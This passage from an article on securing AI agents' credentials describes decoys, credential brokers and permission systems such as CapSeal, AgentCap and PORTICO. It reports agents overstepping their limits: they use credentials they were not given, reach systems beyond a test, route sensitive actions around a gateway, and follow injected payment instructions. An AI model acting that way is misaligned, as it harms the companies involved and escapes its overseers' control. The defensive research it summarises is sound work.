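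Results from current models may not hold for later ones, which developers could train to recognise decoys. Agents that keep notes can also learn which credentials are fake. Swire's answer to that problem was to fill in old pits and dig new ones at unpredictable times. A company can replace its decoys every week because no program depends on them, whereas moving a real database that often would be expensive.

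A company can also use a decoy to measure how often its own agents use credentials they weren't given, which it can't learn from OpenAI's experiments or Gray Swan's rates. If an agent sets off the alarm during routine work, the company learns of the behavior before the agent finds a credential that works.

An alarm may come too late, though, if the agent tries the real credential first and works as quickly as PocketOS's did. Somebody also has to act on the alarm. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual network activity by its agents on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems two weeks later.

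### When searching becomes cheap

The less an attacker's time is worth, the less protection the delay from secrecy provides. Swire contrasted an assault on a walled city, which loses lives and money, with a probe of a computer network, which a hacker can repeat thousands of times with little effort. Agents reduce that effort further, because they can do tedious searches that few people would bother with.

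Suppose a run costs a dollar and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the hidden address. A discovery then costs $10,000 on average, which may be more than the data is worth to a thief. If the price of a run falls to ten cents, a discovery costs $1,000. To restore the old cost, the company would have to make the address ten times harder to find, and there may be no practical way to do that. If the address were a random link, four extra bits would be enough, because they would make it 16 times harder to guess.

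A company's own agent may not need to expect a search to be worthwhile before starting it, because it looks through files as part of its job and the company pays for the search.

Pavlovic's example of film DVDs shows how obscurity can stop providing protection. Publishers encrypted the discs to prevent copying, but every disc had to contain the key so that players could show the film. Copying was difficult only for people who didn't know where to look. The encryption was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds. Somebody had published that attack early on, but it seemed too obscure for everyday use. An agent that can read the publication and write the program would remove that obstacle for everyone else.

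## Letting an agent use a resource without holding its secret

An agent can manage a company's web domains without knowing the token that makes the hosting provider accept its requests. A credential broker holds the token, decides which of the agent's requests to allow, and sends the allowed ones to the provider itself. The agent stays ignorant of the token because the broker keeps it where none of the agent's tools can read it.

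Few agents work this way so far. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that agent software still handles secrets in ad hoc ways. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which needed credentials. More than half of the servers relied on fixed keys or tokens, like the one PocketOS's agent found in a file.

### One request, step by step

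Suppose an agent has to add the domain shop.example.com at the hosting provider.

1. **Proposal.** The agent asks the broker to add the domain using the credential called "hosting". That name designates the token but reveals nothing about it.
2. **Identification.** The broker works out which agent sent the request. It can ask the operating system which program is at the other end of the connection, so the agent can't pose as another one.
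3. **Policy check.** The broker compares the request with its rules. They might let this agent send requests only to the provider's address for adding domains, containing only a domain name, up to five times a day. If the agent asks to delete a disk, the broker refuses before it touches the token.
4. **Call.** The broker adds the token and sends the request. It connects only to the provider's own server, because an agent that could choose any destination could have the token sent to a stranger.
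5. **Filtering.** The provider's reply might repeat the token, for instance in an error message. The broker removes it and passes the rest to the agent.
6. **Record.** The broker logs the request, its decision and the result.

The agent learns that the provider added the domain. Its context, transcript and notes contain no token that it could leak.

### What full disclosure would reveal

The design passes the full-disclosure test. Even if an agent had the broker's source code, all its rules and the name of every credential, the broker would still refuse to delete the disk. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for controlling agents that is also designed for an attacker who may know tool names, object identifiers and file paths.

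The credential itself fails the test. Ganesan points out that secrets in vaults and behind proxies are usually still bearer tokens. An agent that finds an old copy of the hosting token in a settings file can bypass the broker if it can reach the provider directly. The company has to remove old copies, and it can also block every network route to the provider except the broker's. Where the provider supports it, binding the token to a key that only the broker holds would make a stray copy useless.

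A broker makes the secret easier to protect. Only the broker needs a copy, and because the agent refers to the secret by name, an administrator can replace it without changing anything on the agent's side.

The company also has to remove tools that do the same job without the broker. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that checks an agent's requests and supplies credentials only after approving them. When two agent programs still had their own command-line, file and web tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

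### CapSeal: sealed secrets

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built *CapSeal*, a broker that separates asking for a permission from using it. An agent first requests permission for one kind of action, such as sending requests to one address on one server. If the policy allows this, CapSeal returns a handle, a string that stands for the permission. The agent sends the handle with each later request, along with a new sequence number, a one-time random value and the time. CapSeal accepts a handle only in the session and over the connection it was issued for, so if an agent copies one into a public ticket, readers can't use it.

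CapSeal is stricter with SSH, the usual way to run commands on a remote machine. Existing software can let a program log in with an SSH key it never sees. But the program can then log in wherever the key works, so hiding the key does little to limit it. CapSeal instead runs the command itself, and only if the command fits an approved template and the remote machine proves its identity.

The threat model assumes that an attacker can control what the agent reads and make it send any request. It also assumes that the broker and the operating system are trustworthy, and that the attacker doesn't have administrator access to the broker's machine.

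Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two setups that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used scripted prompts to test whether the agent would reveal a credential, use one outside its permitted scope, or complete a legitimate task.

| Measure | Direct access, both setups | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that leaked a web service's key | 100% | 0% |
| Trials that leaked an SSH key | 0% | 0% |
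| Trials with use outside the permitted scope | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The design nearly guarantees the result in the first row, because an agent can't print a key it never received. The trials could still have exposed a leak through the broker's replies, but none appeared. The third row provides little evidence about CapSeal's limits on use, because the setups without a broker did equally well.

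CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, far less time than a model needs to write either. CapSeal's designers took these measurements themselves, on local servers and with the SSH connection already open. Teams adopting CapSeal also have to change any tools built to borrow an SSH key.

### AgentCap: permissions for one agent and one session

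CapSeal can restrict a payment request to the right bank and the right form, but the request may still have the wrong recipient. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a check on where details such as the recipient came from.

AgentCap puts a policy engine and a gateway between the agent and its tools. When the model proposes a call, the engine checks it against a written policy. If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource, stated purpose, expiry time and maximum number of calls. The gateway checks the token and which agent is presenting it before forwarding the call, so another agent that reads the token can't use it.

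In AgentCap's example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient's name must come from a trusted source. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber, but a note in the transaction history contains an instruction to pay somebody else. Both payments are the same action with the same stated purpose. AgentCap blocks the second payment because the recipient's name appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted.

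Each refusal also cuts the agent's trust score by 30%. With the default settings, an agent loses its permission to change anything after two refusals and all its permissions after three. This limits how long it can probe the policy for gaps, but an agent that makes three honest mistakes also loses all its permissions.

The threat model lets the attacker control documents, tool results and messages from other agents. It assumes that the policy is right, that the attacker can't forge signatures, and that every call goes through the gateway.

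Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054), two public benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in what an agent reads.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeed without AgentCap | Attacks that succeed with AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
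| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The last column covers tasks without an attack. AgentDojo had only 97 of these and InjecAgent 51, so the drops amount to between one and seven tasks, and each setup was run only once. The drops are therefore rough estimates of the lost performance. Each of AgentCap's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

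Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only tried to make the agent write a particular answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others exploited gaps in the policy, such as a detail it didn't protect. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves from descriptions of the tools and tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. A company that doesn't know its agent's future tasks would probably find it harder to write suitable policies.

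They left tests against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind on a related system, which takes the agent's permissions from the user's request so that nothing the agent reads can widen them. The adaptive attacker failed on all 30 targets outside those permissions, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. On full benchmarks without attacks, PACE lowered task success by at most three percentage points. Its designers also ran these tests themselves.

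### Attenuation: handing on less than one holds

Agents increasingly give parts of their work to other agents, which need their own permissions. Attenuation means passing on a weaker permission than one's own. Suppose a supervising agent may read and change all of a company's reports until 17:00. At 14:00 it asks a worker agent to summarise this year's reports and lets it read one folder for ten minutes. At 14:05 the worker starts a helper.

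| Agent | May do | Where | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Read and change | All reports | 17:00 |
| Worker | Read | The 2026 folder | 14:10 |
| Helper | Read | The 2026 folder | 14:10 at the latest |

The worker can't give the helper access until 15:00 or let it change a report, because the worker doesn't have those permissions itself. In a chain of any length, the last agent can do only what every earlier permission allows. The company therefore doesn't have to trust the worker to pass on permissions sensibly.

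AgentCap checks this by comparing the new permission with the old one. The new permission must cover the same action and resource, allow no more calls, expire no later, and allow fewer further handovers so that a chain can't continue forever. Because the resource must stay the same, AgentCap would let the supervisor shorten the time to ten minutes but not narrow "all reports" to one folder without first getting a separate permission for that folder. Ganesan proposes a more flexible rule that lets a permission shrink to fewer services or actions as well as a shorter time.

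When the helper makes a request, AgentCap's gateway follows the chain of signatures back to the original permission and checks that nobody has revoked any part of the chain. Revoking the supervisor's permission therefore also cuts off the worker and the helper. In Suresh and Gao's own scenarios, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen a permission or reuse it in an unrelated session. The helper may still have time to copy the whole folder in ten minutes.

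### Withdrawing a permission when the job ends

Ten minutes is a guess at how long the worker will need, so the permission may expire halfway through the summary or stay valid for several minutes after the worker has finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a coding agent's permission once the reason for it has ended.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it finds that the change affects a second file, it asks for access. The task's written contract lets the agent request that file, so PORTICO issues a handle for it. The handle stops working once the tests pass. PORTICO bases the decision to end access on a test it ran itself, so the agent can't keep or regain access by claiming that the work is or isn't finished.

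The agent may still remember the file's name, but it can no longer open anything with it because it has lost the authority to do so. Leaving an address unmentioned does the reverse, since it withholds the name without removing the authority.

The threat model assumes that an attacker can mislead the agent through files, documentation and tool results. PORTICO must receive every tool call before it takes effect, and attacks that break out of the sandbox are out of scope.

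To test the withdrawal of permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never ended them. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reread a file after the job had ended. It also blocked every attempt in six further cases, where an agent tried to use an old handle to change files, alter version-control data or contact a server. The other version blocked none of these attempts. The results confirm that PORTICO works as intended, but they don't show how often agents would try to reuse an old permission.

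PORTICO reduced task completion more than AgentCap did. In the main set of coding tasks, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools and files. With only their starting permissions and no way to request more, they finished about a fifth. In extra tests on real software projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and some agents failed to request a new one. Each grant also takes an extra turn, because the agent can't use the new handle until its next step.

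Most of these runs used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. Santos-Grueiro tried three stronger models on only three tasks each. The main tests also used the same contracts to control the agents and to judge whether they had broken the rules, so a mistake in a contract would not have shown up as a violation.

Another comparison tested whether hiding options from the agent improves safety. One version of PORTICO showed the agent a longer list of actions it could request but enforced the same rules. Neither version carried out a forbidden action. With the longer list, the agent made more blocked attempts in one set of tasks (84 compared with 67) and fewer in another (39 compared with 48). Hiding options therefore made no measured difference to safety when the system checked every call.

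### Brokers in use

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a broker in a commercial service that runs agents for customers. In the original design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so a malicious instruction only had to get Claude to look for them there. Anthropic considered giving the agents narrower tokens, but decided that this would rely on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with them, which might fail as models improve.

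Anthropic instead put the tokens in a vault outside the sandbox where the code runs. When Claude calls an outside tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the right credential from the vault and makes the call. The harness never receives the credential either. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the access token while setting up the sandbox, and says Claude can then send and fetch code without handling the token. It doesn't explain where the token is stored after that, which matters because Claude's code runs in the same sandbox.

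Separating the parts also cut the median wait for the first output by about 60%, because a session no longer has to wait for a sandbox it may not need. Anthropic's post explains the design but gives no figures on attacks, so it doesn't show how well the design resists them.

A vault also doesn't make narrow permissions unnecessary, because Claude can still ask the proxy for anything that its tools allow.

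GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that work on software projects. The agent's container holds no secrets. A proxy holds the token for the language model, a gateway holds the tokens for other tools, and a firewall limits where the agent can connect. GitHub also holds back the agent's changes until the agent has finished. Ordinary software then discards any kind of change the project's owner didn't allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets from the text.

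*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports on a group of agents in healthcare. An audit had found their credentials scattered across startup scripts and settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The new design puts a proxy beside each agent and moves all the credentials into it. An attacker who takes over an agent can send requests through the proxy but can't take the credentials and use them elsewhere.

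### Harm within the rules

As long as the attacker controls the agent, the proxy will carry out any request that its rules allow. GitHub warns that an agent with no secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues, so it limits the number of changes an agent can make.

It is harder to stop several harmless requests from adding up to a harmful one. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to post in a public support forum. Each request passes the check, but together they can publish the records. Kodathala lists this as an unsolved problem for aiAuthZ. Still, in a banking test, the gateway blocked all seven malicious calls, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

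AgentCap lets a policy forbid an agent from holding certain permissions at the same time. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, AgentCap's analysis tool examined all 28 pairs and found that the policy ruled out six. A system with 100 permissions would have 4,950 pairs, and some harmful combinations involve three or more permissions.

The rules can also be too broad. If PocketOS had used a broker that allowed any request to its hosting company, the broker would have forwarded the request that deleted the database. Santos-Grueiro tested such a mistake by adding an unrelated file to the list of files the agent could request, and PORTICO granted access to it. AgentCap's analysis tool can find rules that contradict each other, such as conditions that prevented the customer-service agent from ever deleting a customer. But it can't detect whether a rule allows something its author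 didn't intend.

Narrow rules block legitimate work, as PORTICO's results show, so companies have a reason to loosen them. Writing good rules also takes time, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how much.

### One program with every key

A broker gathers many credentials in one place, which makes it a valuable target. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between companies' software and AI model providers, often holds a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, according to Goldman, a security expert quoted in SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. In April 2026 attackers exploited a serious flaw in the part of LiteLLM that checks callers' keys, which they could do without credentials if they could reach the gateway. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that they reached sensitive information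 in the gateway's database within days of the flaw's publication.

Jin and colleagues suggest running the broker in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents are hidden even from the operating system. Ganesan proposes replacing most stored tokens with keys that secure hardware creates and never releases, each valid for only one service. Someone who copied the broker's files would then get no usable keys. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, and a broker would still have to hold ordinary tokens for services that accept nothing else.

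A company can also divide its credentials among several brokers. GitHub, for example, keeps the model's token apart from the tokens for other tools, though it still has to trust its firewall, proxy and gateway. Dividing credentials among copies of the same broker helps less, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the software can exploit it in every copy they can reach.
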